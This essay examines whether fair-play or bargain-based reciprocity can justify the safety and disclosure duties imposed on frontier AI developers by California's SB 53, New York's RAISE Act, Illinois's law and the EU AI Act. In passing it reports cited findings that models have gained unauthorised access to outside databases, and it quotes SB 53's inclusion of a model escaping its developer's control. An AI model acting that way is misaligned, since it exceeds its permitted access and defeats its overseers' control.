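# Reciprocity arguments for imposing safety obligations on frontier AI developers

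## The duties on frontier developers and the reasons offered for them

Governments in the United States and Europe have begun to place special legal duties on the small number of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Lawmakers usually justify those duties by the damage such models could do. A reciprocity argument is based on what the companies have received: text that millions of people put online, research that taxpayers funded, and protection under the law. On this view, the companies owe the public something in return, and in one version they owe safety work and openness about it. Most writers who start from that premise conclude instead that AI companies should pay compensation or give the public a share of ownership.

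Ordinary software firms do not have to publish plans for preventing mass casualties or file incident reports with an emergency agency. A state that requires this of a few AI companies needs a reason for treating them differently.

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes mostly identify them by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. The newest American law covers companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Developers' legal duties fall into two categories that overlap considerably. Safety obligations require them to assess, test for, reduce and report severe risks from a model. Transparency obligations require them to disclose information, such as safety plans, test results, incidents or training data.

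### The laws as of December 2026

California was the first American state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2026 (law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The statute (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sorts companies into two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations is a frontier developer and must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

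A frontier developer counts as "large", and has many more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. It must also summarise its risk assessments with each release and send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, by default every three months.

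The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, lost jobs or copyright disputes.

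New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. By agreement with her, legislators then replaced its original threshold, based on computing cost, with the $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's law nearly clause for clause but cuts the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. It also bars large developers from operating frontier models in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, large developers pay for their own oversight in pro rata shares. These rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Registration had already opened by mid-November 2026, when the state attorney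 general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first of the three laws to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks, among other things, whether a company has kept to its own published framework, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) treats as the crucial point. Under the engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the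 result. Disclosure filings and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, and frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm also argues that the three laws together work as a national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. That standard may not last, because a bipartisan draft in Congress would preempt (override) state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

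The European Union's AI Act singles out frontier models by their capability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by use (software that screens job applicants, for example), with its general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which can be dangerous whatever their intended use. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of business users. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. Of all the duties in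 these laws, this one comes closest to addressing what developers took, although its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce existing rights.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Training compute | Revenue test for the full duties | Incident reports due | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Above $500m | 15 days | $1m per violation |
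| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Above $500m | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Above 10^26 | Above $500m | 72 hours | $3m for later violations |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | In force since 2 August 2025 | Above 10^25 (a presumption) | None | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

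All three state laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

### The reasons lawmakers give

American statutes often open with findings, in which the legislature states why it acted. California's legislators justify their law by the danger of advanced AI, writing that without careful development, such systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risk. They add that the leading companies already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislators adopted much of the same wording.

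A second reason is the need for evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers face a dilemma because regulating too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting too long may leave people exposed. They think SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies produce evidence about risk while public bodies check their claims. They add that some dangers are no longer hypothetical, since models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation, John Bailey similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The need for evidence explains why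 the duties take the form of disclosure better than it explains why companies should supply the evidence at their own expense. The statutes rely on the finding about risk to justify that requirement, and a reciprocity argument would be another way to justify it.

No legislature has used reciprocity to justify the duties it places on frontier developers. In the first finding of California's act, legislators credit the state's "remarkable public and private universities" for its lead in AI, but they derive no duty from this. The same act sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the duties on developers do not depend on whether they use it. New York's charge for oversight looks a little like a fair-share rule, but it divides the cost of supervising companies among them, regardless of what they received from the public. This does not refute the reciprocity argument,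 because legislators pick reasons that will win votes and survive a lawsuit. They could point to a plausible danger, so they didn't need a contested claim about what developers owe the public.

### What a ground does

In philosophy and law, the ground of a duty is the reason that justifies imposing it. Similar duties can have different grounds, and they then respond differently when circumstances change. For example, motorists must carry insurance because driving endangers other people. This duty applies to everyone who drives and protects anyone they might hit. It may require more cover for a riskier vehicle, and it ends when the motorist sells the car. A doctor, by contrast, might have to spend three years in a rural clinic because the state paid for her training on that condition. Her duty applies only to those who took the money. She owes it to the state, the agreement sets how much she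 owes, and it ends after three years however safe or dangerous her work turns out to be.

A ground for frontier AI rules therefore has to answer five questions:

- Who carries the duty?
- What do they owe?
- To whom do they owe it?
- How much do they owe?
- When does the duty end?

The reasons offered for a duty also have to support that particular duty. An argument might show that AI companies owe the public a great deal of money without justifying a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours.

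SB 53 does fairly well on this test when judged by its stated rationale, which is risk. The duty falls on companies whose models are large enough to be dangerous, though training compute is only a rough stand-in for danger, and the revenue test has more to do with who can afford compliance. These companies owe testing, precaution and disclosure, all of which relate to the danger. They owe them to the people at risk, with the state acting on those people's behalf. Consistent with this, California and Illinois both direct incident reports to their emergency-management agencies, and New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue. The care owed is proportional to foreseeable risk. The duty could also end for a particular model, because California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the definitions still track the frontier, and a model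 that counts as dangerous today could later fall outside the law.

If these duties were a debt for benefits received, they would apply differently. A small company that trains a modest model on the same web pages as a frontier developer has used the same public resource, but SB 53 does not impose these duties on it. A debt also would not shrink just because the developer's product had become obsolete.

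### Four meanings of reciprocity

Writers on AI use the word "reciprocity" for at least four different ideas, and an argument that works for one of them can fail for another.

The simplest form of reciprocity is returning a benefit. A neighbour feeds your cat while you are away, and you feed hers when she travels. You owe the return to the person who helped you, and only if she meant to help. The duty is also hard to enforce, because a state can make people pay debts but cannot make them grateful. This idea plays a smaller role in the AI debate than one might expect, because almost nobody who wrote a web page in 2010 meant to help an AI company.

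Fair play concerns a shared effort. If housemates take turns cleaning the kitchen, one who cooks there every night should take a turn too, even if nobody did anything for him in particular. He owes this to everyone who has been cleaning. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls gave this idea its modern form, and Robert Nozick wrote the best-known criticism of it.

Exchange on agreed terms requires consent beforehand. For example, an employer might offer to pay for a training course on condition that the employee stays for two years. The employee can refuse, but if she accepts, the terms determine what she owes, regardless of what the course was worth to her.

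Lawyers say there is reciprocity of risk when people endanger each other about equally. Two cyclists riding side by side do, so neither has a special complaint against the other, but a lorry driver overtaking them puts them in far more danger than they put him. Despite its name, reciprocity of risk belongs with arguments about harm and risk, because it involves no benefit.

The term "reciprocity argument" is best kept for arguments that a company owes duties because of benefits it has received or may receive. These arguments take two main forms. According to the fair play argument, those who benefit from other people's cooperation must carry a fair share of its burdens. According to the bargain argument, the state may attach duties to the benefits it grants.

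### Data, research funding and legal protection

Three kinds of benefit come up in these arguments. The data commons is the text, images, code and other material openly available online, which many people made and developers use to train their models. Research funding is the public money behind much of the university and government science that the models build on. Legal protection covers existing or proposed rules that shield developers from claims they would otherwise face. One example is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. It would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Lawyers call this kind of conditional protection a safe harbour. The law that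 Illinois enacted in July was a separate bill.

These benefits differ in whether anyone can withhold them. A public good, such as street lighting, is something that people cannot easily be kept from using and that one person's use does not use up. Published research is close to a public good. So is most of the open web, since a company that copies an encyclopedia article leaves it intact for the next reader, although site owners can put pages behind a paywall or try to block the programs that collect training data. A legislature can grant legal protection to some firms and refuse it to others, which gives the state something to bargain with. The state has much less to bargain with over web pages that companies copied years ago, so a claim about past data or past research has to rest mainly on fair play.

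A free rider benefits from a shared effort without contributing a share, like a household that drives on a road its neighbours paid to clear of snow but gives nothing towards the clearing. Using a public good does not by itself make anyone a free rider. A tourist who walks home under the street lamps has used one, and few people would say she owes the town. Anyone who calls frontier developers free riders must also claim that the people who filled the web or paid for the research were engaged in a shared effort that took real work or money, and that the companies have not already contributed their share, for instance through taxes or free services.

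## The fair play argument: those who benefit from a shared effort owe a share in return

In a 1955 essay on natural rights, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that someone can owe a share of the effort in an enterprise he never agreed to join. When people run a joint enterprise by rules and give up some freedom to follow them, they gain a right to similar restraint from anyone who has benefited from theirs. The beneficiary owes this restraint to the other members, even if the rules let officials enforce it.

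The American philosopher John Rawls published a fuller version in 1964 and called it the duty of fair play. He set four conditions:

- The scheme is just, and its members all gain from it.
- It produces its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
- Cooperating costs each member something, or at least restricts his freedom.
- A member who stops cooperating can still enjoy the benefits as long as most of the others carry on.

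Rawls argued that under these conditions, a person who has accepted the benefits must do his part. His principle is narrower than Hart's, which required only that the person had benefited.

Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, argues that some of Rawls's conditions are unnecessary. Suppose a town bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold if half the residents ignored the ban. Someone who waters his lawn in the evening does no damage, but he still takes advantage of the neighbours who obey. Simmons also doubts that the whole scheme must be just. He thinks a person who accepts some of the benefits owes a share of the burdens in proportion to them. Both changes help the case against AI companies, because one company's copying doesn't stop other people from using the web, and companies that gain more would owe more under a proportional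 rule.

### The argument applied to a frontier developer

The fair play argument for duties on AI companies has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people take part in a cooperative scheme that produces something valuable, such as the data commons or publicly funded science.
2. They bear burdens to keep it going, such as work, money or limits on what they may do.
3. A frontier developer has accepted the benefits of the scheme.
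4. Anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme owes a fair share of its burdens.
5. The developer has not yet carried its share.
6. Therefore, the developer owes the other people in the scheme a fair share of its burdens.

Safety obligations follow from this conclusion only with the added premise that a fair share consists of testing models and reporting incidents, rather than paying money or giving something back in kind. Philosophers have argued mostly about the general principle in premise 4 and about what counts as accepting a benefit. But for AI companies, the claim that a cooperative scheme exists is at least as hard to defend.

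### Benefits that nobody asked for

Robert Nozick attacked the general principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours find a public address system and use it to entertain the neighbourhood. They assign you and the 364 other adults one day a year each to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. By the time your turn comes, after 138 days, you have sometimes opened your window to listen, but you would rather have no broadcasts at all than give up a day to run them. Nozick thinks you don't have to take your turn, and he concludes that nobody acquires duties to a scheme just by benefiting from it. He makes the same point with someone who throws books into people's houses and then demands payment.

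An AI company could likewise say that people posted their writing on the web without asking whether the company wanted it, and that their defenders now claim the company owes something in return.

Simmons replies that Nozick's examples are all about bystanders. He distinguishes receiving a benefit from accepting one. If a mad doctor kidnapped you and injected you with a drug that made you stronger and cleverer, you would have benefited without accepting anything. Simmons then changes Nozick's story. The tap water in the neighbourhood has turned yellow, and a majority votes to dig a well that the residents will pay for and maintain. Jones angrily announces that he wants nothing to do with it. Once the well is finished, he takes water home from it every night, knowing that nobody will miss it. Simmons concludes that Jones is a free rider who owes a share of the work, even though he never consented.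 If that is right, Nozick was wrong to think that only consent could create such a duty.

For Simmons, accepting a benefit means either trying to get it and succeeding, or taking it willingly and knowingly. Jones did the former. It is harder to accept what Simmons calls "open" benefits, which people cannot avoid without serious inconvenience. Police patrols are an open benefit, because you would have to leave town to escape them. A police officer who watches your house at your request while you're on holiday provides a benefit that is only "readily available". People accept open benefits only if they think them worth the burdens that come with them and understand that they come from other people's cooperation.

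This defence saves the principle but means that it rarely applies in politics. The rule of law, national defence and pollution control are all open benefits. Many citizens hardly notice them, and others think they cost too much or regard them as something bought from the government with taxes. Simmons concludes that fair play gives very few citizens, and probably none, a duty to obey the law.

In *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Song (2012) accepts Simmons's test but thinks most citizens pass it. In American survey data from 1972 to 2006, 95.7% of respondents called voting very or somewhat important, and 95.1% said the same of jury service. When asked to rate the importance of paying one's taxes on a seven-point scale, 91.4% chose one of the top three points. These answers show that people support their system of government, but it is less clear that they would knowingly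 choose its benefits in return for the burdens they now carry. Song also discusses the objection that people tell pollsters what they think pollsters want to hear, since far fewer people vote than say that voting matters.

### Duties without acceptance

Other defenders of fair play drop the requirement of acceptance. In *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, Arneson (2011) describes a village threatened by bandits, where some of the farmers take turns guarding the borders of the valley. A farmer who stayed out of the scheme would be safer because of them, whether or not he wanted their help. Arneson holds that we owe "a fair return for services rendered" (quoted in Song), and that a person can owe it without having accepted the service.

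One of Arneson's reasons for rejecting a test of acceptance is that it lets people off too easily. Someone could avoid finding out where his benefits come from, so that he never accepts them knowingly. Or a racist could refuse to contribute because he objects to a scheme that gives black and white members the same return on their contributions. On Simmons's account, the racist has not willingly accepted the benefits, so he owes nothing. Song concedes that wilful ignorance is no excuse but defends Simmons on the racist, because someone who turns down a contract for terrible reasons still hasn't signed it. Garrett Cullity sides with Arneson in *Moral Free Riding* (1995), which sets out when it is unfair not to pay for goods that one person can use without leaving less for others, and does not include voluntary acceptance among the conditions.

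George Klosko has worked out the most detailed theory of this kind. In Klosko's *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, a public good creates a duty for the people who receive it if it meets three conditions:

- It is worth the effort that they must put into providing it.
- It is presumptively beneficial, which means we may assume that people cannot lead satisfactory lives without it.
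- The scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

National defence is his main example. A citizen, Adam, receives it whether he asks for it or not, and since he could hardly live well without it, we may presume he would pay for it if he had to. Adam's duty comes from receiving the benefit, not from an imaginary agreement to buy it. Nozick's broadcasts create no duty on this theory because nobody needs them.

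Klosko also asks what happens if Adam says he doesn't want to be defended. When a provider can withhold a benefit, someone who refuses it owes nothing. If Beth turns down a kidney from a donors' scheme and the doctors sedate her and transplant it anyway, she owes the scheme nothing. But if she wants the kidney, knows that the doctors will ignore her refusal, and refuses only to escape the duty that comes with it, she does owe a share. Adam is in a similar position, because he loses nothing by refusing national defence that he will receive anyway. Klosko therefore requires Adam to explain how he would manage if his refusal took effect. A sincere pacifist who would face an invasion without an army might pass this "alternative test", but most people would not.

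Simmons replies that Klosko's view is a "disguised Natural Duty theory", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) reports. A natural duty is one that people have simply as moral agents, whatever they have received or agreed to. Klosko's explanation of why Adam must contribute depends entirely on how badly people need defence. Simmons suspects that the real reason is an unstated duty to help supply essential goods to those around us. Adam would have that duty even if he had never benefited from the scheme, so it would not depend on whether he was free riding.

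The philosopher I. Taylor argues that natural duties cannot explain everything citizens seem to owe. It is hard to believe that we all have a natural duty to ensure everyone has access to a national park, but once a state sets one up, its citizens may well owe a share of the cost. Fairness could explain why the duty starts only when the park exists. A national park is hardly indispensable, though, so Taylor's example supports fair play in general better than it supports Klosko's version.

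The same dispute affects the argument about AI companies. Someone might say that frontier developers owe safety work because everyone depends on public safety. Simmons would call that a natural duty, which would apply even to a company that had trained its model entirely on data it made itself. The argument may be good, but it does not depend on what the company received from anyone. Koltonski (2016), in *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefits Proviso Mistake*, argues that even under fair play, people can owe a share without receiving the benefit that most writers assume is required. If he is right, a duty of fairness need not be a return for anything.

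### Companies compared with citizens

The fair play argument can apply to companies without Klosko's conditions, because companies accept benefits far more plainly than citizens do. Those conditions fit companies badly, since they concern what people need to live satisfactory lives, and no one needs a trillion words of training text for that.

Citizens are born into a state and cannot easily leave, but an AI company chooses to collect its training data. Its engineers write programs to gather web pages and decide which ones to keep. The company can ask its lawyers about the risks beforehand, and it could train on less material, buy licences, or go into some other business. In Simmons's terms, the pages are readily available rather than open, and the company resembles Jones carrying water home from the well. Nozick's objection that other people should not be able to force their schemes on us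 therefore carries little weight here.

Simmons also required people who accept an open benefit to know that it comes from a cooperative scheme, and he suggested that the same may hold for benefits they seek out. A company could answer that it thought public web pages were free to take. Song's point about wilful ignorance weakens that answer, since a firm with a legal department is well placed to find out the terms on which people publish. But the company can be blamed for ignoring a cooperative scheme only if one exists.

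The other benefits are less clear-cut. Companies deliberately use publicly funded science when they read papers and hire the people who wrote them, but they also benefit from a general level of knowledge that they could not avoid. Courts, contract law and police protection are open benefits for a company, much as they are for a citizen.

Robert Phillips was the first to build a theory of business ethics on this principle, in *Stakeholder Theory and A Principle of Fairness* (1997). According to stakeholder theory, managers have duties to groups such as employees, customers, suppliers and local communities, as well as to shareholders. Phillips thought the theory lacked a moral justification and a way to decide who counted as a stakeholder. He found both in Rawls and Simmons. Under his principle, "persons or groups of persons" who voluntarily accept the benefits of a mutually beneficial scheme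 owe cooperation "in proportion to the benefits accepted", if the scheme requires some sacrifice from its members and free riding is possible.

In his later book, *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, Phillips uses the principle to establish that a duty exists and who owes it to whom. What the duty requires depends on the norms of the organisation and its stakeholders, which they should test through discussion. He accepts that a company owes nothing on grounds of fairness to the natural environment or to campaigners, because they have contributed nothing to its cooperative scheme and it has accepted no benefits from them. It still has other duties, such as not harming the environment needlessly.

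Applied to AI, the fair play argument would give a novelist whose books were used to train a model a claim on the developer. A farmer who has never written anything online would have no such claim, even if a model helped someone make the weapon that killed her. Safety laws, however, protect both equally. A developer might owe the novelist safety work that also protected the farmer, but if it neglected that work, the farmer could not call that unfair and would have to object to the harm instead.

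Phillips's theory has drawn criticism within business ethics. Harry Van Buren's *If Fairness is the Problem, Is Consent the Solution?* (2001) proposes to rebuild his principle and combine it with consent, using a theory that bases business ethics on social contracts. That would make fair play more like an agreement on terms, but few people who posted online before 2020 agreed to any terms with an AI company. Phillips's theory also concerns what managers ought to do for the people their organisation depends on. A state that wants to compel managers to do it needs a further reason, unless the scheme's own rules already give officials the power to enforce the duty, as Hart allowed they might.

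### Whether there is a scheme with rules

Simmons holds that a cooperative scheme does not exist where there is "no consciousness of cooperation, no common plan or purpose". He thinks modern states are too large and impersonal to qualify. The open web has no membership, common budget or rota, so by his standard it is even less likely to qualify.

Song's conditions are less demanding. A scheme needs only to produce benefits and require something of its participants, and someone who takes the benefits must know this. Opposing tennis players are not working together for a common good, but one who cheats still treats the other unfairly, because she exempts herself from rules that both must follow for there to be a game. Likewise, a company that joins its competitors in a trade body to develop shared technical standards acts unfairly if it uses the standards without contributing.

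Song accepts several exclusions from Simmons. People who benefit others without knowing that they are coordinating have not created the right kind of scheme. Neither have people who work together out of charity and would be horrified if anyone felt obliged to repay them. Much of the web seems to fall into one of these two groups, since someone who posts a recipe, reviews a hotel or answers a stranger's question about plumbing usually does it for her own reasons or as a gift. Wikipedia is a stronger candidate, because volunteers write and check articles under shared rules. So are software projects whose licences set terms that users must meet in return. The data commons may be better understood as many separate schemes, mixed with a great deal of material that belongs to none.

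A critic also has to say which rule the company broke. A software licence may require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the code, and a website may tell automated programs to stay away from certain pages. A developer who ignores these rules may well be acting unfairly. But the rules deal with credit, sharing and access, and a developer could follow all of them and still release a model without testing whether it helps people make weapons. Simmons doesn't think a scheme needs rules, as long as it assigns burdens fairly. If he is right, the argument about the web could still hold without rules, but it would then be hard to say what a company's share is.

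Publicly funded research is a better example of a scheme, since the state has rules and officials, and taxpayers carry a real burden. But the main rule is that people pay their taxes. A company that has paid what it legally owes can say that it has done its part, just as the citizens Simmons describes regard public services as something they have already bought. A critic could answer that the company's tax bill is too small for what it gained from public science. That may be true, but it would be a reason to raise the company's taxes.

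Song's example of the trade body suggests a different scheme, in which the members are the developers. Suppose several companies agree to delay each release until they have finished certain tests, and the public comes to trust AI products more as a result. A developer that skips the tests while enjoying the trust would be free riding on its competitors. Here, unlike in the other cases, its fair share would be safety work, because that is the burden its competitors carry. The developer would owe this duty to its rivals, however, and the duty would have nothing to do with training data. It would also require a common rule that the companies really follow, and the safety frameworks each company writes for itself might not amount to one.

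### What a fair share consists of

If a developer does owe a share in some scheme, it might want to choose how to contribute. It could argue, for example, that letting millions of people use its chatbot for free counts as its share. Tosi and Zhu disagree about whether fair play allows contributors to make this choice.

Tosi (2017), in *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, argues that people who benefit from a shared scheme can't repay it in whatever form they choose. Those who kept the scheme going accepted its rules, and part of their burden was that they couldn't choose how to contribute. Someone who picks his own form of repayment claims a freedom that the others gave up. Tosi's example is a train system that relies on passengers to buy tickets but doesn't check them. A passenger who boards without a ticket has not paid his way by being good company, even if the other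 passengers value his conversation as much as the price of a ticket.

Jiafeng Zhu sees a "justificatory gap" here. If fairness is about sharing benefits and burdens, any contribution of equal value should do. A resident who refuses his turn at repairing the communal well could install a better pump instead. Tosi replies that a scheme needs particular contributions and would probably collapse if everyone contributed in whatever form was most convenient. That seems right for railways, which need fares. It is less convincing for the web, where most contributors never settled what anyone should give back. A developer's appeal to its free services is therefore harder to dismiss there.

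One advantage of fair play over gratitude is that it can settle what someone owes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains, people who do you a favour have no special right to decide what you should do for them in return. Klosko, in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, argues that theories based on gratitude or tacit consent have trouble specifying exactly what citizens must do, and that fairness can overcome the problem. But on Tosi's account, the scheme's rules set the amount and form of what is owed, so a company cannot substitute free products for what the rules require, and its critics cannot invoke the scheme to demand safety tests that the rules don't call for.

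Fair play can also keep poor arrangements in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a critic who calls it "a powerfully conservative principle", since people owe their share to the scheme that exists, even if a different one would have served them better. If accepted practice on the web lets anyone copy what others publish, the principle favours the developer. The encyclopedia replies that people who owe a share in a scheme may still try to change it.

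Rules can also give someone the authority to create new duties. In Tosi's version of the well, the neighbours let Jones assign emergency repairs to whomever he chooses, as long as he does it fairly, and the person he picks then has a duty to do them. Tosi thinks legislatures work the same way on a larger scale. On this view, a developer that enjoys the rule of law in California would have a fair play duty to obey SB 53, including its rules on incident reports. This is the most direct way to derive a safety obligation from the principle.

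It does not, however, give legislators a reason to pass such a law. Fair play obliges a developer to do its part under the rules of the schemes it benefits from, whether those rules concern safety or parking, just as it obliges a café owner to obey hygiene rules and a driver to keep to the speed limit. Including safety in those rules needs its own justification. Tosi also requires a scheme to distribute its burdens fairly, so legislators who place special burdens on a handful of companies still have to explain why those companies should carry them.

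## The bargain argument: the state may set terms when it grants a benefit

Under the bargain argument, a company that accepts a valuable benefit the government could have withheld must carry out the duties attached to it, like a doctor who owes rural service because the state paid for her training. For a frontier developer, the benefit might be protection from certain lawsuits, time on a publicly owned computing cluster or a government contract, and the duties might be safety tests, audits and incident reports.

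A developer that copied much of the web in 2021 owes nothing under the bargain argument until it accepts a new benefit on stated terms. This avoids several of the problems with fair play, which bases obligations on benefits a company has already taken. Nobody has to show that the web is a cooperative scheme or work out a fair share of its burdens, because the terms settle who owes what. The terms can also require safety work directly, so nobody has to explain why a company that took text should owe tests for weapons risk in return. Nozick's complaint about unrequested benefits loses its force too, since a company can turn the benefit down.

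The right to refuse also limits the argument, because a developer that declines the benefit takes on no duties under it, however dangerous its models are. Accepting the benefit doesn't make every term fair either. If a government controlled the only road out of a town, it could demand almost anything from residents in exchange for using it, and few people would think the residents' agreement justified the demand. Anyone who relies on the bargain argument therefore has to show that the government was entitled to withhold the benefit and that the terms are related to it.

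### Promises that companies make on their own

Frontier developers have already committed, at least on paper, to serving the public. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and OpenAI's charter says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares the corporate structures behind such promises. Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a non-profit, added a business with capped profits and is now a public benefit corporation, which combines profit with a stated social purpose. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with a trust that exists to protect its long-term mission. Lévesque concludes that all three end up resolving conflicts in favour of their financial interests, whatever their structure.

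These commitments are promises rather than bargains. The company writes them itself and gets nothing from the state in return, so the state has no benefit to withdraw if the company breaks them. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, not the people its mission names as beneficiaries.

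OpenAI's history contains a bargain of this kind. In 2016 it applied for tax exemption as a charity and told the tax authorities that it aimed to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity. A charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could therefore negotiate terms when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The terms require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. OpenAI had volunteered its promise to humanity, but part of it became a commitment to state officials only because they had power over the charity's assets.

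### What earlier governments gave and asked for

*Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the oldest American case that people cite for the bargain idea, fits it badly. By the 1870s, nine firms ran Chicago's big grain elevators and agreed their storage charges with one another. Illinois capped the charges and required the owners to take out a licence, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Morrison Waite borrowed a phrase from Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, and held that a business "affected with a public interest" must accept public control. Waite reasoned that an owner who puts property to such a use in effect grants the public an interest in it, and can withdraw the grant by closing the business. So the owners were making the grant to the public, and the state had given them nothing in particular. Justice Stephen Field dissented on that point. He thought a state could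 control a firm's prices only if it had given the firm some special privilege, because control was an implied condition of the privilege.

Field's position, which is close to the bargain argument, lost. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about the price of milk, the Court stopped asking whether a business belonged to a special class and let states regulate any trade for an adequate reason. An American legislature therefore doesn't need to give a company anything before regulating it. A bargain is useful when the state wants something that it could not require, or that legislators would not pass without an inducement.

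Broadcasting is a clearer case of duties that depended on a grant. More people want to broadcast than the available frequencies allow, so the federal government licenses stations to use a frequency for a few years at a time. In return, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required stations to cover public issues fairly and to give airtime to people they had attacked. In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The Supreme Court sided with the commission in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). Justice Byron White reasoned that a licence gives its holder a temporary privilege rather than ownership, and that the government may require the holder to share the frequency with others. The commission abandoned its fairness rule in 1987.

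Five years after *Red Lion*, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. The justices did not discuss *Red Lion*, but the obvious difference is that newspapers don't need a licence to print. SB 53 and its counterparts don't require a licence to train a model either, so on this point a frontier developer looks more like a newspaper than a radio station.

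The nuclear industry's bargain with Congress is the one that most resembles current offers to AI companies. In the 1950s, insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage per reactor, and utilities did not want to bear the rest. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress capped liability for an accident at $560 million, and the government agreed to cover the $500 million above the private insurance. Operators had to buy that insurance. Later amendments made them give up some legal defences after a serious accident and contribute to a shared pool if damage at any reactor exceeded its cover. People living near planned reactors in the Carolinas sued because the cap could leave them with less than they had lost. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), finding that the Act gave victims a reasonable substitute for the claims it limited.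 Liability protection is an awkward thing for a legislature to offer because it gives away other people's right to sue, and those people have the strongest interest in what the legislature gets in return.

The original terms of Price-Anderson were mostly financial, and reactor operators' safety duties came from their licences under a different part of the law. In 1988 Congress joined the two for the contractors that run the government's own nuclear sites. The government covers these contractors against accident claims, and since then it has been able to fine those that break its nuclear safety rules, originally by up to $100,000 per violation. American law therefore has a precedent for attaching safety duties to protection from liability, but it concerns companies that had already chosen to work for the government, at the government's own facilities.

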